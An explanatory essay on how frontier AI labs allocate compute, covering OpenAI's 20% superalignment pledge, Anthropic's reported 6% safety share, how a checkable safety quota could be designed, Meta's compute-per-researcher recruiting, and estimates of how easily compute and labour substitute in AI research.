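One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year for four years. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

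Many people took OpenAI's promise to mean a fifth of all its compute. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and left out the words "to date". Those words matter because they tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while its total was growing very fast.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total tripled every year. If the company set aside 20 of those units for the whole four years, safety's share of current compute after *t* years would be

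0.20 / 3^*t*

The table compares this with the less generous reading, in which OpenAI sets aside only 5 units in each year.

| Date | OpenAI's total compute | Share if safety gets 20 units | Share if safety gets 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| July 2027 | 8,100 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

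If growth is smooth, OpenAI would have about 7,280 unit-years of compute over the four years. On the generous reading, safety research would get 80 of them, or 1.1%. A fifth of the total would be 1,456 unit-years, about 18 times as much.

OpenAI's computing capacity actually grew faster than this, from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. If "secured" meant chips already in use, a fifth of the July 2023 total was at most about 20,600 H100 equivalents, or 1.2% of the total at the end of 2025. Using all 1.7 million, OpenAI could have delivered the whole four-year pledge in about 18 days. The pledge would be larger if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received.

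OpenAI's total compute in the example would have been about 250 units when it disbanded the team after ten months. The team should still have had 8% of that on the generous reading, several times the share The New Yorker reported, and 2% on the 5% reading. On the reading that left most of the compute to the fourth year, 1% or 2% might have been enough.

OpenAI could therefore argue that it has not broken its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and work by other teams might count, because the company pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI doesn't appear to have made this argument or published how much compute it has used on the problem. A promise gives researchers very little protection if the company can keep or break it depending on what it counts.

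### Shares, rules and proposals in 2026

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published a figure for safety's share of its research compute. It estimated that safety work used about 6% from July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate comes from a September disclosure that also covers how much research AI does itself and how well people oversee AI agents.

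A single week is a short sample, because a large run that starts or stops can change every other project's share. At OpenAI, the number of GPUs on one kind of training fell by more than half in a week that August. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually serious about safety, so it benefits if people think 6% is a lot. It said it would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated to slow frontier development, which Amodei has called for. It doesn't appear to have promised to keep the share at 6% or higher.

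Even so, Anthropic's 6% may be a larger share of total compute than OpenAI's 20% would have been by then. If Anthropic used half of its compute for research, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2025, safety received about 3% of the company's total. In the example above, OpenAI's pledge had shrunk to 0.7% of its total by July 2026, even on the generous reading.

European rules require resources for safety but set no percentage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people who manage the most serious risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute, and to give the teams that test models enough compute for long and repeated tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety chapter.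 Meta refused to sign. A regulator could use these terms against a lab whose testers had no GPUs, but "appropriate" is vague, and the terms may not cover research on controlling future models.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and 24 co-authors proposed a much larger share in *Science* in May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded its team. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No frontier lab appears to have adopted the proposal, and no major government seems to have made it law. Anthropic's share of compute for safety would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third. That comparison is inexact because a research budget also includes salaries, and a lab could devote a larger share of its payroll than of its GPU time to safety.

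### What counts as safety work

Any fixed share needs a definition of safety work, and much of that work happens inside post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI's 2023 announcement listed this among its "current techniques for aligning AI". It is also a large part of why ChatGPT was a useful product, and Leike worked on both ChatGPT and its predecessor, InstructGPT. A lab would find it hard to divide the GPU hours in such a project between safety and product development.

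This gives a lab an easy way to meet a quota. The table shows how a hypothetical lab could raise its safety share from 2% to 20% without reallocating any GPUs.

| What the lab counts as safety work | Share of research compute |
|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | 2% |
| The above, plus tests for dangerous abilities | 3% |
| The above, plus training models to refuse dangerous requests | 6% |
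| The above, plus all reinforcement learning from human feedback | 20% |

Supporters of a guaranteed share can reply that a lab should count only the compute that safety adds. If a post-training run would take 1,000,000 GPU hours without its safety training and takes 1,060,000 with it, the lab counts 60,000. People will still disagree about how much compute the run would have used without safety training, but the lab can no longer count the whole run. Publishing each category separately would also help, because readers who care mostly about future models could ignore the other categories.

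OpenAI's reorganisation in 2024 raised a related objection, that safety researchers do better work alongside other researchers. Those who work closely with the people training the next model can test it early and may be able to change how it is trained, while a separate team could develop a method that nobody ever uses. OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its main research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this defence seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

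But a lab can spread its safety researchers across teams and still give their projects a protected budget. That budget matters more when the researchers are spread out, because outsiders can no longer judge how much safety work the lab is doing by the size of a team. OpenAI has also reorganised again since then. Axios reported that the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026, and Wired reported that the teams working on alignment for its most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization".

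### People, agents and monitors

Some safety research depends more on good people than on GPUs. Twenty-five researchers sharing 20,600 H100s would have had more than 800 each, costing about $14 million a year per person at $2 per GPU-hour. OpenAI's leaders may have doubted that so small a team could make good use of that many. That would be a reasonable argument for starting below 20% and raising the share as the team grew, but it is a weaker excuse for rejecting requests that were already much smaller.

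AI agents also make it easier to turn GPU time into research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a total of 800 hours. They used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the task's performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Agents probably do best on problems like this one, where progress can be scored. It is much harder to score an argument about whether a future model would deceive its developers.

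The agents cost $22.50 an hour each. If 25 researchers each ran nine of them around the clock for a year, they would cost about $44 million, or half a percent of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025. A small guaranteed share could therefore pay for a lot of this kind of research. Training large misaligned models on purpose, as the Superalignment team planned to do, would cost much more.

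Monitoring is becoming another large use of safety compute. As labs let agents write code and run experiments, they use other models to read what the agents do and flag anything suspicious. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in the same July week. If a monitor needs a twentieth as much compute as the agents it watches, monitoring would use 0.6% of research compute, and a lab that promised 6% to safety would have 5.4% left for other safety work. If agents came to use half of the lab's research compute, monitoring would need 2.5%, leaving 3.5%. Safety researchers would lose about a third of their share even though the lab still provided the 6% it promised.

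A lab can avoid this by counting monitoring as part of the compute needed to run agents. If a team wants 1,000 GPUs for its agents, the 50 more that monitor them would also come out of that team's allocation, and the guaranteed share would be only for research.

### Whether labs need a quota

Leaders sometimes put safety ahead of their main model without any quota. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models in August 2026 because of security and alignment concerns. This is good evidence that the company's leaders will accept delays when a danger seems close. But OpenAI moved most of the GPUs it took off Astra's reinforcement learning that week to other classes of model. Some of that work may have been safety research, though OpenAI hasn't said so. A lab that is good at stopping risky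 runs may still neglect to fund years of research on how to make them safe.

Researchers can also bargain for safety work. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. Employees said they had helped push OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers, and the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. None of the concessions Curi describes is a share of GPUs, but researchers who can change a company's position on regulation could probably win one if they asked together. Their influence depends on how badly competitors want to hire them and would weaken if labs needed fewer people, but a written guarantee could remain in place after that.

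Guaranteed shares have drawbacks. Ai2 found that GPUs reserved for particular projects sometimes sat idle, though a scheduler can lend them to other teams if the safety team can take them back quickly. Managers may also treat the minimum as a maximum, so a lab that would have given safety 10% in a good year might give it only 6% once it has promised 6%.

### What a checkable commitment would specify

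OpenAI's pledge left out almost everything an outsider would need to check it. A better pledge would specify the total that the percentage refers to. A share of the research compute used each quarter grows with the lab, whereas a share of a past total becomes a smaller part of the lab's compute as the lab grows. The pledge should also set a minimum for every quarter, so that the lab can't leave most of the compute to the final year. The lab should count H100-equivalent hours instead of chips, because otherwise it could meet the target with old hardware.

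Suppose a lab with 500,000 H100 equivalents for research promises at least 6% to safety research. A quarter of 13 weeks has 2,184 hours, so the lab has about 1.09 billion GPU hours and must give safety researchers 65.5 million. If they get only 50 million because leaders moved GPUs to a product launch, the lab adds the missing 15.5 million to the next quarter's minimum. It adds nothing if the GPUs were available but the researchers had nothing ready to run. The lab could tell from the scheduler's records which of these happened, provided that safety jobs could actually reclaim GPUs lent to others.

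The commitment should also name the person who controls the budget and state what happens to it if the lab disbands a team. The Superalignment researchers moved to other jobs, and no public document shows who, if anyone, took over their claim to the compute.

Somebody outside the lab then has to check the numbers. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk assessment teams, and to let them monitor figures such as its compute allocation. Evaluators could draw a random sample of 200 jobs labelled as safety work, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its GPU hours, and ask what each was for. If 30 were ordinary product work, about 15% of the reported safety compute would be mislabelled, give or take 5 percentage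 points, and a reported share of 6% would mean an actual share of about 5%.

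## The case for few researchers with many GPUs each

A lab can give each researcher more GPUs without buying any by employing fewer researchers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this part of his plan when he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. That July, he told The Information in an interview, *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook* (Lessin, 2025), that people he recruited used to ask how large their responsibilities would be, but AI researchers now ask for as few people reporting to them and as many GPUs as possible. He expected Meta to have "by far the most compute per researcher", which he considered an advantage both in doing research and in attracting researchers.

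Zuckerberg wanted 50 to 70 top researchers, a group small enough that its members could "fit the whole thing in their head". He set no deadlines, and he wanted few layers of management because he thinks technical skills decay quickly once people become managers. By September he was saying Meta was already "way higher on compute per researcher than any other lab", according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He gave no figures and was recruiting at the time.

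### Why fewer people might learn faster

Suppose an experiment takes 336,000 GPU hours. Ten researchers with 200 GPUs each will each finish one experiment after ten weeks. A single researcher with all 2,000 GPUs finishes one every week and can use each result to design the next experiment. Both arrangements produce ten experiments from the same GPU hours, but the single researcher has nine chances to correct a mistaken idea.

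This is a big advantage if each experiment depends on the one before. The advantage is much smaller if the ten ideas are unrelated, and ten people will probably think of a wider range of ideas than one person. The example also assumes that a job runs ten times faster on ten times as many GPUs. Large jobs usually speed up by less than that because the chips spend more time exchanging results.

Small teams also have less to coordinate. A team of 50 has 1,225 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, while a team of 500 has 124,750. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) blames the failure of Meta's largest Llama 4 model partly on competing research directions that no leader chose between. The team adopted some design choices without proper ablations, which are tests that change one component at a time to measure its effect. It also switched to a new source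 of web data in the middle of the training run and struggled to clean it. A small group with a clear leader might have avoided some of these mistakes, but more GPUs per person would not have prevented them.

### What the average leaves out

A hypothetical lab with 100,000 research GPUs and 500 researchers has 200 GPUs per researcher. If a flagship run takes 60% of the GPUs, 40,000 remain for everything else, or 80 per researcher. That is only an average, and the actual split may be very uneven. If leaders give 30,000 of the 40,000 to 50 favoured researchers, those 50 have 600 GPUs each and the other 450 have about 22 each.

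A recruit should therefore ask not just how much compute the lab owns or rents, but also how much is available for experiments during a flagship run and how much she may use without approval. The table compares two hypothetical labs.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Research GPUs | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Researchers | 500 | 200 |
| GPUs per researcher | 200 | 150 |
| Share taken by the flagship run | 60% | 20% |
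| Experiment GPUs per researcher | 80 | 120 |
| Share of experiment GPUs that people may use without asking | 5% | 25% |
| GPUs a researcher may use without asking | 4 | 30 |

Lab A has more compute per researcher, but a researcher with an unusual idea could use over seven times as much compute at Lab B before having to persuade a manager.

The average number of GPUs per researcher is less misleading for people who want to work on the flagship run, since the run's GPUs are used for their work. Zuckerberg may have had this in mind. Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the lab's core team, TBD Lab, to a boat on which every member has to contribute. But people working on a shared run don't each decide how its GPUs are used, and a recruit who asks for the most GPUs may hope to use them for her own ideas.

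Meta's figure also depends on which GPUs and people the company counts. Zuckerberg claimed the largest fleet of any company and, immediately after, the most compute per researcher, but Meta uses much of that fleet to recommend posts and choose advertisements. Earlier in 2025, the company had told investors that most of its capital spending supported this core business.

TBD Lab had about 50 members in September 2025. If they had 100,000 GPUs, that would be 2,000 each. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) reports that in May 2026 Meta announced a new organisation of about 3,000 engineers to make reinforcement learning tasks full time. Including these engineers would reduce the average to about 33. The engineers probably need far fewer GPUs than the researchers do, but the lab could not train its models the same way without their work.

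Zuckerberg's claim could still be true. Kan and his co-authors, who write for SemiAnalysis, counted only the data centres they could assign to Meta's AI lab, and projected that the lab's training compute would be comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through 2026 and 2027. If that projection is right and the lab employs fewer researchers than either company, each of its researchers has more compute on average.

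### GPUs as a reason to stay

Labs also use compute to keep people they already employ. Google offered Anna Goldie more compute when she was about to leave. Ricursive Intelligence, the start-up she founded with her former DeepMind colleague Azalia Mirhoseini, has raised $335 million. Goldie declined to say how much compute it has, but said the amount is on par with Google's offer, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives.

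With half its money, Ricursive could rent about 4,800 GPUs for two years at $2 an hour. The half is a guess, and founders like to say they have plenty of compute. But if the estimate is roughly right, Google was willing to allocate thousands of chips to someone it wanted to keep.

Since the two amounts were similar, Goldie must have left for some other reason. She said she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". As a founder, she also owns part of her company, and that stake could be worth far more than a salary, so her choice doesn't show how much she valued control compared with money.

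Noam Shazeer had much more influence at Google than most researchers, but even he could not protect his teams' compute. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back from his start-up, Character.AI. Less than two years later, he sent one of his teams a note saying that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026). He left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

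The timing makes compute a plausible reason for Shazeer's departure, but he had others. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* recounts that he first left in 2021 after Google decided not to push hard on a chatbot he had championed. He may have cared more about which projects the company backed than about his own team's share. The Information's *Google’s $2.7 Billion AI Hire Tests Company’s Speech Limits With Inflammatory Posts* reported that he had also come into conflict with Google over something unrelated to compute. OpenAI's offer to him doesn't appear to be public. OpenAI's president says that every team there is short of GPUs, so Shazeer probably expected a larger share, or more say over it, rather than an end to the shortage.

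Google lost other prominent researchers around the same time. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, announced his move to Anthropic two days after Shazeer's announcement, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). A month later, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that the competition for AI talent had hurt Google more than any other company.

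量子位's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese summary of foreign press reports, says that Demis Hassabis was long unhappy with the compute his projects received, and that this was part of the reason he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. It also says that Sergey Brin sometimes moves resources himself to projects he thinks are important. If this second-hand account is accurate, a promise of GPUs from a researcher's manager, or even from the head of the lab, may be unreliable.

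### Why control can matter more than quantity

Several former Google researchers told Bloomberg that they had better access to compute as founders. Andrew Dai, who left because he didn't expect Google to fund his idea, said that a start-up that pays for a year of compute will get it and that "no one's going to take it away from you."

Having more GPUs can matter more than being certain to keep them. Suppose a project needs 1,000 GPUs for three quarters, and each quarter there is a one-in-four chance that leaders at a big lab take them for something else. If the project can resume afterwards without losing progress, it takes four quarters on average. It would take five at a start-up with 600 GPUs that nobody can take away, so the researcher is better off staying at the lab.

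But interruptions can do lasting damage. People find other work, and some of the Google researchers whose projects the company paused in 2024 abandoned them. If every interruption forces the team to start again, the lab's average becomes

(0.75^−3 − 1) / (1 − 0.75) ≈ 5.5

quarters, and the start-up finishes sooner with 40% fewer GPUs.

Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) after leaving OpenAI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that start-ups are not as far behind in GPUs as they seem. He said that the larger labs raise far more money but spend much of it on serving customers and on research for product features, so the gap in what remains for other research is much smaller.

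SSI had raised $3 billion by then. If it spent $1 billion a year on GPUs, that would be a ninth of the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025. With 50 researchers, SSI would have $20 million for each, compared with $18 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 500. If OpenAI spent only 5% of its research compute on work outside language models, that would be $450 million, less than half of SSI's budget. Sutskever's argument is therefore strong for ideas that OpenAI would treat as marginal, but weak for anything that needs a training run of OpenAI's size, because SSI's researchers would have only a ninth of OpenAI's GPUs even if they pooled them.

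Start-ups also have to find GPUs to rent. 量子位 reports that some cloud companies now want contracts for several years, with up to 30% of the price paid in advance. Renting 5,000 GPUs for three years at $2 an hour each costs $263 million, and a start-up could have to pay $79 million of that upfront, which is more than Dai's company, Elorian, raised at its launch. Rents can also rise before a start-up signs a contract. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a start-up that hadn't yet signed could afford 28% fewer GPUs with the same money.

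GPUs may be getting easier to rent. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post from November 30, describes Anthropic handing back rented chips and SpaceX lowering its rents. A start-up could benefit from this if it had waited instead of locking in three years at the earlier price.

Some founders rent their chips from the company they left. According to 肖 (2026), in *谷歌AI人事动荡*, Jeff Dean's new lab, Discovery Loop, has Alphabet as a founding investor and gets its compute from Google Cloud. In their August article on Google, Kan and colleagues describe this as a pattern in which top researchers leave, raise billions from outside investors and Google's venture fund, and spend the money on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. They now get chips under contract, after having to compete with Google's customers for them as employees.

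### The researchers who went back to OpenAI

Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, had many of the advantages that founders describe. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, and few people could yet use its only product, a tool for adapting existing models. Its founders could decide how to use nearly all of its GPUs. Yet in January 2026, co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. At least two more researchers were reportedly leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

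Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggest compute as one possible reason for the departures. A lab without customers can use most of its GPUs for research, but it may not be able to get enough of them because Nvidia gives priority to its largest buyers. This was the reporters' own analysis. The one source they quote on motives, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff, said the departures had more to do with money and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The same person mentioned frustration over what products the startup would make, but thought it had since resolved this.

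Zoph's case is harder to interpret because the two companies disagree about how he left. Murati told staff that she had fired him, while Fidji Simo told OpenAI's staff that he had already said he was considering leaving. All three men joined Simo's product side of OpenAI rather than Mark Chen's research organisation. People who mainly wanted GPUs for research would more likely have joined Chen, who helps decide who gets them.

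### Meta's results so far

Zuckerberg hired many of the people he wanted. Meta had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, most of them from OpenAI. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung later joined from OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined late that year. Daniel Gross, who had founded SSI with Sutskever, left it for Meta.

Meta has found it harder to keep recruits than to hire them. Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, a Meta spokesperson confirmed to Fortune. Meta hired three people from OpenAI's compute team in April 2026, and one had quit by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure organisation, according to SemiAnalysis. Sam Altman, who was then losing staff to Meta, had called its approach to hiring "somewhat distasteful" and warned that it could lead to deep cultural problems, according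 to Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg says OpenAI and Anthropic researchers are flocking to Meta's AI*.

In September 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was also leaving, and had delayed his exit until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant. Two months earlier, SemiAnalysis had put him first on its list of Meta's notable research hires and had written in the same article that letting top researchers leave might be a death sentence for the lab.

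Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the lab's first model on April 8, 2026. On most benchmarks, the model was behind DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, open models from Chinese labs that SemiAnalysis considers too short of compute to reach the frontier. If Meta did have the most GPUs per researcher, that was not yet enough to beat labs with far fewer GPUs in total.

Meta then improved quickly. SemiAnalysis tested Muse Spark 1.1 in July and judged it roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for general agentic use, and in August it placed Muse Spark 1.2 above Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had been using Gemini to moderate content because it worked better than Llama, and that Muse Spark has taken over a growing share of that work. In October Meta released a new family, Muse Wonder. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes it as built to run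 personal and professional agents. But models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon in November.

This is a respectable recovery for a lab that had to rebuild its team, but it only weakly supports Zuckerberg's idea. Even in SemiAnalysis' optimistic case, Meta would not catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic until the end of 2026. Meta also changed its leaders, data sources and data centres as well as the size of its core team, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from giving each researcher more GPUs.

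### Separating compute from pay

Meta offered its recruits money as well as GPUs. Patel and his co-authors put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, about 100 times what comparable researchers earned. Zuckerberg told Lessin that many of the reported figures were inaccurate, but didn't give the correct ones.

A recruit with a $200 million package would earn $50 million a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, exclusive use of 2,000 GPUs would cost Meta about $35 million a year, which is less than the recruit's pay. Across the whole company, though, pay is the smaller expense. Seventy such packages would cost $14 billion, while Zuckerberg was talking about spending hundreds of billions on compute. If a better researcher makes even a few percent better use of that compute, the salary may be worth it.

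When people accepted both the pay and the GPUs, we can't tell which mattered more. Cases where one of the two stayed about the same are more informative. Goldie turned down more compute from Google and found a similar amount elsewhere. Knight left a lab that advertised the most compute per researcher for one that openly complained of a shortage. But Shazeer left soon after Google cut his team's compute, and Jerry Tworek left OpenAI after its leaders refused him more. These few cases suggest that offering GPUs does little to keep someone who wants to leave for other reasons, while cutting or refusing them can push out someone who might have stayed.

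GPUs may be a weak offer partly because a lab can take them back. A researcher's pay is in her contract, and she keeps what she has earned even if the company changes its plans. Zuckerberg doesn't seem to have said whether Meta guarantees any recruit a fixed number of GPUs, or for how long.

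## Is research held back more by compute or by people?

A team that loses GPUs can sometimes compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models or writing more efficient code. If this usually works, a lab can lend research GPUs to a product launch, or give exploratory and safety researchers only a small share, without slowing research much. If it usually doesn't, cutting a team's GPUs nearly stops its work. Zuckerberg's plan to hire few researchers and give each many GPUs would then make more sense, because extra researchers would add little without extra GPUs. Large bets would also make more sense, because a team couldn't get the same results without a large run.

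### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research output is

R = A(aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

where K is compute, L is labour, A is how productive the two are together, and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity is s = 1/(1 − r). Compute and labour are substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At s = 0 they are useful only in a fixed ratio. If every experiment takes one researcher a week and 1,000 GPU hours, for example, a researcher without the GPU hours has nothing to do.

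If a = 0.5 and the staff stays the same, ten times the compute multiplies output by about 4.3 at s = 2, because (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² ≈ 4.3. At s = 1, the formula becomes A × √(KL), and output is multiplied by 3.2. At s = 0.5, output is multiplied by only 1.8, and even unlimited compute would at most double the original output. The table also shows what happens when a team loses compute.

| Team's compute | Output at s = 2 | Output at s = 1 | Output at s = 0.5 |
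|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| A tenth | 43% | 32% | 18% |
| Half | 73% | 71% | 67% |
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten times as much | 433% | 316% | 182% |

Taking away a fifth of a team's GPUs reduces its output by 10% or 11% at all three elasticities, so a manager considering a cut of that size hardly needs to know s. The elasticity matters much more for large cuts. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got 1% or 2% of the company's compute after being promised 20%. If the team had planned its work around 20%, it had at most a tenth of the compute it expected. A tenth would have been enough to do 43% of that work at s = 2 but only 18% at s = 0.5.

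### Two estimates from the same data

For a long time, economists had to guess the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, assumed it was 1 for compute and scientists. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate for frontier AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute.

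Their method relies on changes in prices. When labour becomes more expensive relative to compute, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per person, and it will shift further if the two are easy to substitute. In the formula above, this gives

ln(K/L) = s × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If w/p doubles, compute per person should rise fourfold at s = 2 but only 1.4-fold at s = 0.5. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to the data, with a separate constant for each lab, and got an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

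They then measured K as the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, instead of as raw compute, because experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more large experiments.

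The two results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If each operation costs half as much but a frontier-sized run needs ten times as many, the run costs five times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout the period. If compute is measured in operations, they bought more of it as it got cheaper compared with people, which suggests that the two are substitutes. But when it is measured in large experiments, labs kept buying it as it got more expensive, apparently because people couldn't replace it.

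Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two measures. They have better data for raw compute, but adding the size of the lab's training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The data also have a serious gap, because Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in that year implies that experiments and other development work used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if the true ratio is constant, because the regression's constant term absorbs the error. But a fixed ratio also assumes that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed in ten years. The estimate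 of −0.10 therefore comes from data in which that number doesn't vary, even though it is the input being studied, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when only the years since 2020 are included, so an elasticity of 1 or slightly less also fits the data well. With another way of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. Labs may also have bought more compute per person because they learned around 2020 that larger models work better. Chips were getting cheaper at the same time, so the regression could wrongly attribute the effect of that discovery to falling prices.

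### What labs could measure instead

Both economists have since helped write a longer paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, but acknowledges that this would be expensive. Varying the number of AI agents instead of people would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

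The managers' answers would have to be very precise. In the example above, doubling compute alone raises output by 46% at s = 2 and by 33% at s = 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the compute would separate the two cases better, but managers would be guessing, since most have never seen such an increase. No lab appears to have published results from such an experiment or survey.

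A lab's spending also suggests how much more research it would get from adding people or compute. If a lab spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on people adds as much research as the last dollar it spends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which output rises when the lab has 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay, which would mean that 10% more researchers add about 3% more research. The effect may be smaller at OpenAI, where projected research compute in 2025 came to about $18 million per researcher. If employing a researcher costs $2 million a year, people account for a tenth of combined spending on people and compute, and 10% more researchers would add only about 1% more research.

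This suggests that labs believe a shortage of compute holds them back more than a shortage of people. But their leaders may be wrong. Spending also depends on supply, since a lab can't quickly buy all the GPUs or hire all the excellent researchers it wants. And the calculation only works for small changes, so it doesn't show how a team would cope with losing most of its GPUs.

### Do small experiments hold at scale?

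Whitfill and Wu's two estimates would matter less if researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. A lab that can trust tests a thousandth the size of its flagship run can do a thousand of them with the same compute. A small team could then make a lot of progress by designing its tests well.

Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), came out of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut the training time by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI reported in early 2025 that it needed about half as much compute with Muon as with the standard optimizer, and later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

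But Moonshot had to change Muon to make it work on large models. In its larger runs, some of the values inside the model grew out of control, and its engineers had to fix that. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford also found a smaller benefit, reporting in 2025 that Muon's advantage over a carefully tuned standard optimizer shrank from 1.4 times for a model with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for one with 1.2 billion. Ingenuity and eight GPUs were enough to invent Muon, but it took many more GPUs to find out how much it would help a frontier lab.

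Small experiments can also make a good idea look worse than it is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over three years, those rates compound to a factor of 3.4 for small models and almost 16 for large ones. A researcher who can run only small models would see little of that difference.

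### How far labs with fewer GPUs have kept up

Some labs have come close to the frontier with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. In biology, a small academic team got fairly close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's system scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the compute.

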